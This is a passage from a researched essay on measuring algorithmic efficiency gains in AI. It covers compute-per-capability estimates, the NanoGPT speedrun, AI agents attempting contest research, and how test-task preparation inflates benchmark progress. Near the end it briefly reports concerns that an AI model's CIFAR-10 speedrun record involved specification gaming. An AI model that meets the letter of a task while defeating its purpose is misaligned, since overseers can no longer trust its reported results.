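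Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defends the direct count as the most intuitive approach. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies it to models from 2023 to 2025, using capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median fall in compute across the scores was 16-fold a year. An average using weights that Scher chose by judgement was 57-fold, which the title rounds up. Taking other research into account, Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

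In the same units, the five estimates look like this:

| What stays fixed | Where the figure comes from | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | New training runs, stopped at that accuracy | 1.7-fold |
| Any accuracy on ImageNet | Curve through published models | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) |
| Any loss on WikiText or Penn Treebank | Curve through published models | 2.8-fold (1.5 to 64) |
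| Any score on an index of about 40 benchmarks | Line through the most capable models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Set scores on an index of ten benchmarks | Cheapest known model at each date | 16-fold or 57-fold |

The last two rows include gains from training after pretraining, which the language-model estimate in the third row leaves out, and that alone should make their estimates larger.

### How attention distorts the measurement

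The first and last rows use the observed minimum, which cannot be lower than the attainable minimum. Call the ratio between them the excess:

excess = observed minimum / attainable minimum

An excess of 1 means that the most compute-efficient known model used the least compute possible, and an excess of 4 means that it used four times that amount.

The measured fall over a year is the observed minimum at the start divided by the observed minimum at the end. Each of these is an attainable minimum multiplied by an excess, so

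measured fall = true fall × (starting excess / ending excess)

Suppose better methods cut the lowest possible cost of a fixed capability 3-fold. The measured fall also depends on the excess, which is the ratio of a model's actual cost to the lowest possible cost at the time. If developers lose interest in that level of capability and the excess grows from 1 to 2, the measured fall is only 1.5-fold. If the first model to reach the level was wasteful and a later one is as cheap as possible, the excess might shrink from 4 to 1, making the measured fall 12-fold.

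If developers abandon a level completely, the observed minimum stays flat. After three years in which the true minimum falls 3-fold a year, the excess has grown to 27. If one team then returns to the level and reaches the true minimum, the chart shows a 27-fold fall in a single year. The chart gives the right average rate for the whole period but the wrong rate for every year in it.

Short periods magnify the error. If a fourfold excess at the start disappears completely, it multiplies the estimated yearly fall by only about 1.2 over seven years, but by 16 over six months. This is why removing AlexNet's wasted passes only lowers the yearly figure from about 1.7 to 1.6. In the comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5, a similar kind of waste, spread over one month, gives an absurd estimate.

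Hernandez and Brown reduced the ending excess by doing some of the neglected work themselves, using new training runs and smoother learning rates. Public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun do this work more thoroughly. Nobody did it on purpose in Scher's data, so the ending excess there depends on whether some developer happened to want a small, cheap model at that capability level.

Errors in the data can push the result the other way. Outsiders often have to guess how much compute a developer used, and a method that always selects the model with the least compute will tend to select guesses that are too low. Scher's early results were as high as 200-fold a year, until corrections to the compute figures for a few models brought them down.

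### Does Scher's estimate rest on wasteful models?

One critic argued that Scher's figure came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. People in the field widely believe their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, these models used much more compute than necessary to reach capability levels that no earlier model had reached, and any ordinary successor would look like a breakthrough in efficiency.

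Scher accepts that this can happen. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores as Grok 3 about a week later, apparently with around a tenth of the compute, and a week is too short for methods to have improved tenfold. In reply, Scher removed both models and repeated the calculation. The weighted average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. At three scores where neither model had set a record, compute still fell between 16-fold and 26-fold a year. The critic withdrew the claim but noted that the average had changed a good deal, probably because of one influential model.

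The two models therefore do not explain the median, but the excess may still explain part of it, because the pattern the critic described is general. The first developer to reach a new score usually spends whatever that requires, while later records often belong to small models built to be cheap. At most levels, then, the excess starts large and ends small, even with those two models removed. At the score where Grok 3 set the first record, the fitted fall was about 30,000-fold a year, and without Grok 3 it was still more than 3,000-fold. Neither figure can be the rate at which methods improved, and the records at that score spanned only about seven months.

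If the true fall was 3-fold a year, close to the older estimate for pretraining, the first model would have to have used about 3.5 times the compute it needed, and that excess would have to disappear within nine months, to produce a measured fall of 16-fold a year. This is quite believable, since Grok 4 and GPT-5 differed by more than that within a month. The excess would have to be larger to explain the longer record at a score of 20, which GPT-4 was the first in the data to pass. Compute there fell 8.6-fold a year over 28 months, so a true rate of 3-fold would require GPT-4 to have used about 12 times the compute it needed.

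A factor of twelve is large for one of the leading models of its day, which suggests that the true rate was above 3-fold. The critic agreed that 3-fold was too low for developers catching up with an existing model. But a factor of twelve is possible, because the index gives weight to tasks such as operating software tools, which almost nobody was training models for in early 2023. GPT-4 may have been very inefficient at what the index measures while being efficient at what OpenAI was aiming for. Training aimed at the tested tasks may therefore account for some of the excess.

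The starting point also depends on which companies publish their compute figures. OpenAI's o1 scored roughly the same as Grok 3 before Grok 3 existed, and may have used less compute. The data omit o1 because outsiders have no good estimate of its compute. If it were included, the starting excess at that level might be smaller and the fall less steep.

A comparison within one company avoids some of these problems. Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B with about an eleventh of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a fixed capability would fall more than 40-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it produced about seven times as much text on the tests, so part of the saving in training was offset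 by extra compute each time someone used the model. Before the later stages of training, the two models were still about equally capable despite the large difference in training compute. That difference is hard to attribute to one developer being less efficient than another, because Alibaba trained both models.

### Gains that grow with scale

Large estimates may also be correct, but only for large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the usual picture of effective compute assumes the old and new curves of capability against compute are parallel, which means a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every model size.

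Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, reversed one improvement at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements raised efficiency less than 2-fold. Together, the ones they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design common in language modelling before the transformer, on which nearly all current language models are based. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, the total was less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had inferred.

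Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower, more demanding one. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2023, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its data adds another 3.7-fold, and smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, 88% of that total comes from the switch to transformers and the better rule, the two changes whose value grows with scale.

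The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long and small changes in the fitted slopes greatly change the total. Another version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the total as 6,930-fold. The contrast between small and large scales is more reliable than either total. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, which is less than computer hardware improved over a decade.

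The cost of an old capability may therefore fall slowly for reasons other than neglect. Small models can reach most old capabilities. If the best new methods help mainly at large scale, the attainable minimum for an old capability may fall slowly even when people work hard on it and the excess stays at 1.

The estimate also depends on which older method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large "mixture of experts" transformers, in which only some parts of the model are active for each token. Their advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about 2-fold. The comparison with LSTMs shows steady exponential progress even though nobody invented anything new during the series.

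Growing gains explain much of the 22,000-fold total but less of Scher's figures. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues implies a fall of about 2.1-fold a year over the years that Ho and colleagues studied, which is slower than the original estimate, and it stops in 2023. The later move to reasoning models could be important. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though those models cost much more to run. A single tenfold gain within a two-year period multiplies each year's fall by about 3.2. With a background rate of 3-fold, the total is nearly 10-fold a year, and the excess would not have to be very large to bring the measured figure up to 16-fold.

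### Who uses the most compute?

Estimates that fit a curve through many models have a separate problem, even if nobody has neglected anything. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) adds a term for each developer's methods to the equation of Ho and colleagues. It replaces the number of parameters, N, with e^ε × N, where ε is positive if the developer's methods are better than usual for that year and negative if they are worse. The training data, D, gets a similar term. Outside analysts can observe N and D but not ε.

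That would do no harm if ε were unrelated to compute. Whitfill argues that the two are probably related, because developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. When a developer with better methods also trains on more data, both reduce the loss, but the analyst attributes the whole reduction to the data.

In an invented example, two developers train models in the same year. The first uses 100 times as much compute as the second, and its methods are ten times as efficient, so its effective compute is 1,000 times greater. An analyst who attributes the resulting 1,000-fold difference in results to the 100-fold difference in compute will overestimate the effect of compute. If methods everywhere then improve by a true factor of 10, the analyst will conclude that about 4.6 times as much compute could have produced the same gain, and will report 4.6-fold progress.

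Now suppose the bigger spender's methods are ten times worse. Its effective compute is then only ten times greater, so extra compute appears to help less than it does, and the analyst will report the same tenfold improvement as 100-fold.

If better-funded developers also have better methods, estimates from fitted curves are too low. They are too high only if developers use compute to make up for weak methods, as the critic of Scher's figures believed of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument as a reason the 22,000-fold total might shrink by about a factor of ten. The total would shrink for this reason only if developers were using compute to make up for weak methods, and it is not obvious which of the two patterns is more common.

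Epoch AI's main estimate takes k from models within one Llama generation, which share methods. When Epoch AI instead calculated k from every model with a known compute figure, k rose from 0.168 to 0.22, because the models with more compute also tended to have better methods. This lowered the estimated fall in compute for the most capable models from about 6-fold to 2.7-fold a year.

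## How much cheaper does an old capability become when people work on it directly?

Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun cut the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard by a factor of 31 in under two years, mostly by applying methods that others had already invented. The speedrun's public list of records shows who made each improvement and when.

### What counts as a record

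The task in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) is to train a neural network to a loss of 3.28 or lower on a fixed sample of FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a perplexity of about 27, which means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's 2024 replication of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. His replication took 45 minutes on the same hardware.

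Entrants may change the model's design, the code and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training), but not the stream of training or test text. In January 2025 one entrant reached the target in 2.77 minutes by splitting the text into tokens differently. That was faster than any official record at the time, but Jordan lists the run as outside the rules, though interesting.

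The loss varies a little from run to run, so entrants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average meets the target. Machines vary too, so an entrant reruns the previous record and counts only the improvement over that rerun. In METR's example, the official record was 86.10 seconds. The entrant's rerun took 86.74 seconds and the new code took 86.22, so the official record fell by the difference, 0.52 seconds, to 85.58.

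Jordan has also had to tighten the rules. After the 21st record, Jordan banned a compiler setting that saved about 3 seconds of training but required about 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

### Most of the gain was borrowed

In April 2026, METR sorted the contest's first 77 records by where each record's main idea came from. Imported ideas came straight from a paper or a software library, adapted ideas needed significant changes, and invented ideas originated in the speedrun. Together, the three groups account for the 31-fold speedup.

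| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7-fold | 2.7 |
| Adapted | 3.0-fold | 1.6 |
| Invented | 1.6-fold | 0.7 |

About 86% of the gain, measured in doublings, originated in other people's research. The classification is rough because METR used an AI coding assistant to help classify the records, and many records combine several changes. But the gap between 6.7 and 1.6 is wide enough that it would remain even if many records were misclassified.

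Record 12 is typical of the imports. The entrant switched the code to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other, and the time fell from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. The tool was sophisticated, but the entrant mainly had to adopt it.

The dates of the early records show that an available improvement can go unused for months. The second record, 31.4 minutes, came nine days after the first, and no other followed for four months. Between 4 October and 17 December 2024, fifteen more records brought the time down to 3.57 minutes, nearly nine times faster. One of them applied several known adjustments to the model's design at once and cut the time from 22.3 minutes to 15.2. Those adjustments would have worked just as well in the summer. The attainable minimum was already well below 31 minutes during the four-month gap, and the record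 didn't fall because people were neglecting the task.

This makes it harder to divide a gain into targeted effort and spillover. Most of the ideas came from research done for other models, but the recorded time improved only when somebody spent an evening or a week putting one of them into this program. Neither the ideas nor the work of adding them would have achieved much alone. A commercial chatbot is different because a general improvement to the model can raise its scores on hundreds of old tests without anyone thinking about them.

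Ideas have also spread from the records to large models. The Muon optimizer, which two contributors introduced in record 3, was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models.

### Seven years of progress in two

A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the same gain comes to 1.63-fold a year. That is close to two longer-run estimates that METR cites, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, in which the operations needed for GPT-2-level training have fallen around 1.6-fold or 1.7-fold a year since 2019. Karpathy's replica started the contest with a fairly old design, and the entrants then caught up with years of published research in a few months. The faster rate therefore reflects how quickly people can work through a backlog of existing research, and it would be a mistake to project it forward.

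The totals since 2019 differ because one counts operations and the other measures training time on fixed hardware. Operations fell 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year, which compounds to 27-fold to 41-fold over seven years. Whitfill's 707-fold fall in training time also includes the work of programmers who got the same chips to do more useful operations per second, for instance by storing numbers with fewer digits. If both figures are right, that work contributed another factor of 17 to 26. METR's later note describes the 700-fold figure as a fall in compute, which cannot be right if compute means operations, because operations would have had to fall about 2.5-fold a year.

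Gundlach's total is a fall in cost of about 75-fold. Cheaper chips should make cost fall more than time on fixed hardware, so the two totals are unlikely to describe the same pair of training runs. Training the largest GPT-2 cost an estimated $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy spent $672 replicating it in 2024, which is a ratio of about 75. If Gundlach's figure rests on that comparison, it concerns a model twelve times the size of the speedrun's and leaves out nearly everything the speedrun achieved. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the fall in cost at 600-fold, using another replica, nanochat. A total for "GPT-2-level" training is therefore ambiguous unless the GPT-2 model, the replica and the unit are specified.

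### The quiet months of 2025

The contest stalled again after January 2025. The 21st record, re-timed under the new rules, was 179.8 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists a time of 178 seconds when an entrant upgraded to a version of the PyTorch software dated 13 July. That is a gain of 1% in more than five months, after a fifteenfold gain in the previous eight. The time then halved again by March 2026, although many people watching the stall would have concluded that the task was nearly exhausted.

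Some of the later records depended on new tools and papers, so they could not have come much sooner, but others needed nothing new and might have come earlier if someone had been looking. For example, one entrant removed a block of computation from the model's first layer and found that the model trained faster overall. The revival also owed a lot to a few people. METR interviewed two contributors who together produced 25 of the first 82 records. One of them was active from about September or October 2025 until December, tried something most days, and often needed only about a day per record. The other worked largely on a free chip from Google's Colab service and spent about $3,000 over 18 records.

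Based on these dates, I think neglect explains most of the stall, but not all of it. METR also thinks it conceivable that contributors were using AI without saying so when progress picked up, which would mean the revival was partly due to a change in tools.

### What does one more per cent cost?

In July 2026 METR tried to estimate how much work the records had taken, so that it could compare human researchers with AI agents. It asked the two contributors how long they had spent on six of their records. They estimated 142 hours in all, for a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1% cut in training time. METR then had a language model read the code changes and discussion behind every record and guess the hours involved. The model's guesses for the six records were too low by a factor of 1.58, so METR multiplied all its guesses by that factor.

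The result was about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that cost comes to about $2,500, as rounded by METR. The whole contest up to April 2026 took an estimated 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000, which is less than the $300,000 METR assumes for a junior AI researcher's starting annual salary.

At this rate, halving the training time takes about 69 successive cuts of 1%, or some 1,100 hours of work. But the work required depends heavily on the kind of idea. Up to about record 19, when entrants were mostly importing ideas, each 1% cut cost only around $200. Across the whole contest, an imported idea took about 2 hours of work per 1% cut, and an invented one took about eight times as long. If everyone has ignored a task for years, there will be plenty of ideas to import, so the first people to return to it should make rapid progress for little money.

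More surprisingly, the price hardly rose once the cheap imports had run out. METR expresses this with a standard model of research:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

Here A is the speed of training, R is the research effort, and β is how quickly further gains get harder as A rises. Training speed roughly doubled between early 2025 and early 2026, while the price of a 1% gain stayed about the same. That implies 2^β ≈ 1, so β is close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Within this range, though, it is evidence against the explanation that the quiet months happened because gains had become harder, since the price of gains was similar before and after them.

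The estimate has serious weaknesses, most of which make it too low. It leaves out the researchers who wrote the papers that entrants borrowed from, and anyone who tried for a record and failed. One interviewee also spent around 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, which would more than double the average of about 24 hours per record in the interviews. The language model's guesses were poor for individual records. It guessed about 7 hours for one that had taken its author 40, much of it spent reading. The correction factor comes from only six records and has a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62. I would trust the claim that the effort required stayed level somewhat more than the estimate of the effort itself, but that claim depends on the same guesses.

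### From 40 seconds to 7

Small, regular improvements had brought the time down to 67.6 seconds. One entry then combined many changes and cut it to 39.9 seconds, and Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds in October 2026. At METR's price, the last step alone should have cost about $440,000 in labour. A steady price for small improvements is evidently little help in predicting when someone will find a large one.

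Brunborg's method uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle while the H100s did the training, to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence of tokens, or n-gram, in a large body of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Predicting text from n-gram counts is much older than GPT-2, so some of this saving was probably available throughout the quiet months, but people were working hard on other parts of the problem and didn't notice it.

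It is less clear that a model with hints has the capability that the contest was meant to make cheaper. The table draws on 37 billion tokens, whereas the record-holding model of early 2025 trained on 0.73 billion. On some passages that appear only a few times in the table's text, including parts of *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 and Brunborg's has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary text, such as stock phrases, and the score is as valid as any other under the contest's definition. But part of what GPT-2 had to store in its parameters is now stored in a separate table, so the sixfold fall in training time doesn't measure how much cheaper it has become to train a model that works without the table.

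### Can AI agents find the neglected gains?

If agents could search a neglected task cheaply, a flat line would be much easier to interpret. So far they reuse known ideas well but are poor at finding new ones. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week trial on a separate track of the contest, where entrants may change little besides the optimizer and try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. Two agents made about 10,000 runs and reached 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. They needed ideas from the latest human entries to keep improving, and when the company required every idea to be new, they could not beat the starting point.

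In a later experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models worked without internet access. They started from 3,290 steps, and the best human claim at the time was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. No model produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled published ones. Applying known methods is still a useful ability, because so much of the speedrun's progress came from imported ones.

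An agent's failure to find large gains, on the other hand, is weak evidence that none remain. METR gave agents up to $10,000 each to improve the 85.56-second record of March 2026. The best two, running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found genuine gains of about 1.5% and 1%. Later entrants cut the same record by 92%.

These contests also do not yet show a clear acceleration caused by AI. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that an automated system cut the main speedrun's time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, a gain similar to a human entrant's. The fall from 67.6 seconds to 6.7 is an acceleration, but Brunborg presents the hints as personal work and does not say who or what produced the preceding entry.

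### Other frozen targets

In August 2026 METR looked for signs of AI-driven acceleration in the speedrun and six other long-running series, and found no clear change of pace in any. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that it probably still contains mistakes.

| Series | What stays fixed | Progress up to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | 94% accuracy at classifying small pictures, on one A100 chip | Record cut by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds |
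| Hutter Prize | 1 gigabyte of Wikipedia to compress, on one processor | None since October 2023 |
| Stockfish | Opponent, machine and time limit for a chess program | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 |
| Gurobi | Machine and set of problems for a commercial solver | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | A public library of optimisation problems | Most improvements in late 2019 and early 2020 |
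| Matrix-multiplication exponent | A mathematical quantity | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 |

The matrix-multiplication exponent is the best candidate for a case where progress slowed because the problem is hard rather than because people neglected it. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations, and the record is the lowest value of ω that anyone has proved possible. The record fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, but six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. Those improvements show that mathematicians are still working on the problem, and anyone who finds another has every reason to publish it.

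The chess engine Stockfish has kept improving as people have kept working on it, gaining about 675 Elo points since 2013. A gain of 50 points in a year corresponds to scoring about 57% against the previous year's version. These measurements are unusually precise because a third party plays 20,000 games between every development build and the same older opponent. Language models have had almost no credited role in the work.

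The Hutter Prize requires entrants to compress a text within strict limits on time and memory, without graphics chips, and counts the size of the decompression program in their score. Predicting text and compressing it are closely related, so language models should help a great deal, but the limits exclude the large models in which most of the progress has occurred. The remaining gains may be hard to find under those rules. It is also possible that few people are trying, and I don't think the list of winners alone can rule that out.

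Gurobi sells a solver for problems where some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. The company depends on this product, so it is unlikely to neglect it completely or to hide a speedup it could advertise. Its weak 2025 result could mean that improvements are running out or that staff spent the year on something else, and one release is too little evidence to tell which. MIPLIB collects problems of the same type, but its series counts better solutions that people chose to send in. A burst of submissions followed by a quieter period could mean that people found the easy improvements first or that they lost interest.

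An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the CIFAR-10 speedrun record by 23% in one step, which shows that the task had been somewhat neglected. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* says that people have put some effort into the task but have not pushed very hard. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on Hiverge's 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5 has a claimed time of 1.83 seconds, but METR notes that the organisers have not acknowledged it and there are concerns about specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

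Undisclosed work matters most for the two training contests, because a faster way to train models is worth money to an AI developer. Google says its AlphaEvolve system sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23%, and METR thinks it plausible that developers are finding more such speedups than they announce. Anthropic also limits how much Claude Fable 5 will help with building frontier language models, which could slow public entrants but not its own staff.

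METR's survey also covers software vulnerabilities, where discoveries have accelerated sharply. The project behind cURL, a widely used program, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in less than half of 2026. METR suggests increased spending as one explanation, and Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing flaws. Nobody has announced spending on that scale for chess engines or the compression of Wikipedia, so the lack of a similar acceleration in those series is weak evidence about what AI could achieve there.

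## How much of the measured efficiency gain comes from preparing models for the test?

On two of the most influential benchmarks of 2022 to 2024, preparation for the test explains nearly all of the advantage that newer language models had over older ones with the same training compute. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by giving old and new models the same preparation before testing them.

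"Training on the test task" here means any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. For example, the developers of Qwen 1.5 included examples of instructions and answers in the pretraining data, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like questions and answers. For Gemma and Llama 3, Google and Meta tried different mixtures of pretraining text and checked how the resulting models scored on benchmarks. Choosing a mixture this way shifts the data towards text that raises benchmark scores, even if the developer never deliberately adds exam-style exercises.

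Preparing models for the test is legitimate, because people want models that answer questions, and a model trained only to continue web pages has to learn that skill somewhere. It differs from contamination because the model need not have seen the test's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

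### The same practice for every model

The experiment covered 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages that produce a chat assistant. They ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. MMLU tests their knowledge of the world with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K tests mathematical reasoning over several steps. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention this kind of preparation at about that time. They then fitted an equation:

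A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score from guessing. Models start to beat guessing when log C passes cₑ, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. That advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Next, they fine-tuned every model, training it a little further on a chosen set of examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics exercises. They trained each model on its examples three times. Even for mathematics, this training came to only about 600 million tokens, compared with the 2 trillion used to pretrain Llama 2.

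After fine-tuning, the newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models improved a great deal, and some that had been guessing made double-digit gains. Newer models improved little, as you would expect if training had already prepared them for the test. Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher, and the relationship between compute and score became more regular than before.

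The fine-tuning settings might have happened to suit the older models, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the newer models the best of five learning rates on MMLU and left the older models' settings unchanged. The gap stayed at half a point. They also created an artificial gap by training copies of older models for the tests. These copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. When the copies and originals then received the same further training for the tests, the gap fell to 0.6 points. The method can therefore remove an advantage known to come from preparation, provided both groups get enough further training to make any earlier head start irrelevant.

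### Practice or leaked answers?

Newer models might also have done better because their training data included the test questions. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, and asked the same questions in two formats. In the usual "cloze" format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt also lists all four answers, and the model picks one.

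Newer models had no significant advantage in the cloze format but led by 11 to 12 points in the multiple-choice format. If they had memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage in both. Likewise, the gap on MMLU nearly vanished when the testers switched it to the cloze format. The newer models were better at taking multiple-choice tests but did not necessarily know more. This does not rule out some leakage, especially on GSM8K, and researchers have written new versions of that test to check for it.

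Practice did not remove the whole gap on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Gap before practice (points) | Gap after practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

After practice, the gap was statistically significant only on MMLU-Pro and MATH, and the practice material did not match either test well. MMLU-Pro offers ten answers to each question, but most practice questions had four. When the researchers deleted six wrong answers from each MMLU-Pro question, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Better-matched practice might have removed the rest, or the newer models might really have been better at hard questions.

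### What this does to an efficiency estimate

The equation also converts an advantage in accuracy into an apparent saving in compute. If log C is a base-10 logarithm, an older model needs 10^(θ/α) times as much compute to match a newer one. If accuracy rose 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute (an invented figure), the 7.3-point lead on MMLU would look like a 3.1-fold gain in efficiency. After equal practice, the remaining half-point lead would look like only a 1.08-fold gain.

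Before practice, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰. Practice therefore cut the pretraining compute needed to beat guessing by a factor of about 23, with no change to the models' design or pretraining.

The least compute observed to reach a given MMLU score was therefore far more than the least needed, because hardly anyone had prepared the older models for this kind of test. When developers began preparing models, the excess disappeared, and an analyst looking only at scores and compute would have attributed the change to better methods. Some of the excess was unavoidable at the time, however, because one of the two collections of mathematics exercises dates from 2023, too late for the developers of the earliest models to use it.

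Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best accuracy at each level of compute, with one curve for models from before November 2023 and one for models from after. Giving the models equal practice reduced the area between the curves from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. They describe this as a sixfold reduction in measured progress. This doesn't justify dividing a published efficiency estimate by six, because the area measures accuracy and an efficiency estimate measures compute.

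Preparing models for the test can distort some estimates more than others. The estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues uses loss on ordinary text, so practice with exam questions should barely affect it. Estimates from capability indexes are more exposed. Epoch AI's essay on software progress is also more exposed, because its estimate that the compute needed falls twofold to fivefold a year is based on comparisons of benchmark scores. In one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU than GPT-3, which used the same training compute. GPT-3 presumably had much less practice at such questions, and nobody gave it extra practice before comparing the two.

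Giving models equal practice can also hide progress. Developers of newer models often train a small model on far more text than would give the best score for the compute used, because small models are cheaper to run. Despite this inefficiency, the newer models matched the older ones at equal pretraining compute. Llama 3 8B, for instance, closely matched Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Something other than test preparation must have made up for the inefficiency, so methods may have improved even if θ is zero.

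### Do rankings agree after equal practice?

In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether benchmarks rank models more similarly once every model has had the same preparation. They fine-tuned each of 61 models separately on the training questions from each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then tested each fine-tuned model on questions they had kept back from the same benchmark.

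Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs before practice and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so even tests of the same subject had often disagreed because of differences in preparation.

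After practice, a single underlying score explained 86% of the variation in results, up from 70%. This supports the idea that one number can represent a model's general ability, but only once preparation is equal. Capability indexes use scores from models as their developers released them, so those scores also reflect whatever preparation each developer chose to give them.

Preparing models equally takes much more computing time than ordinary testing. In the earlier study, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips and testing took about 400. Zhang and colleagues argue that testers could offset some of this by using fewer benchmarks, since results on each one would better predict results on the others. But many newer benchmarks have no training questions, so someone would have to write them.

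Closed models are a bigger obstacle. Outsiders can fine-tune them only if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, and some developers do not make this easy. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the providers' problem and hope that such tests will give providers a reason to give outsiders more access. Old models matter as much as new ones for measuring trends over several years, but outsiders cannot prepare a closed model after its developer has withdrawn it.

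The follow-up measured agreement between rankings instead of the newer models' lead, so it did not repeat the first experiment. Its newest models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 families and had at most 14 billion parameters. It would be risky to apply either result directly to the reasoning models of 2026, because reinforcement learning gives those models a lot of practice of a different kind.

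### Better data or better algorithms?

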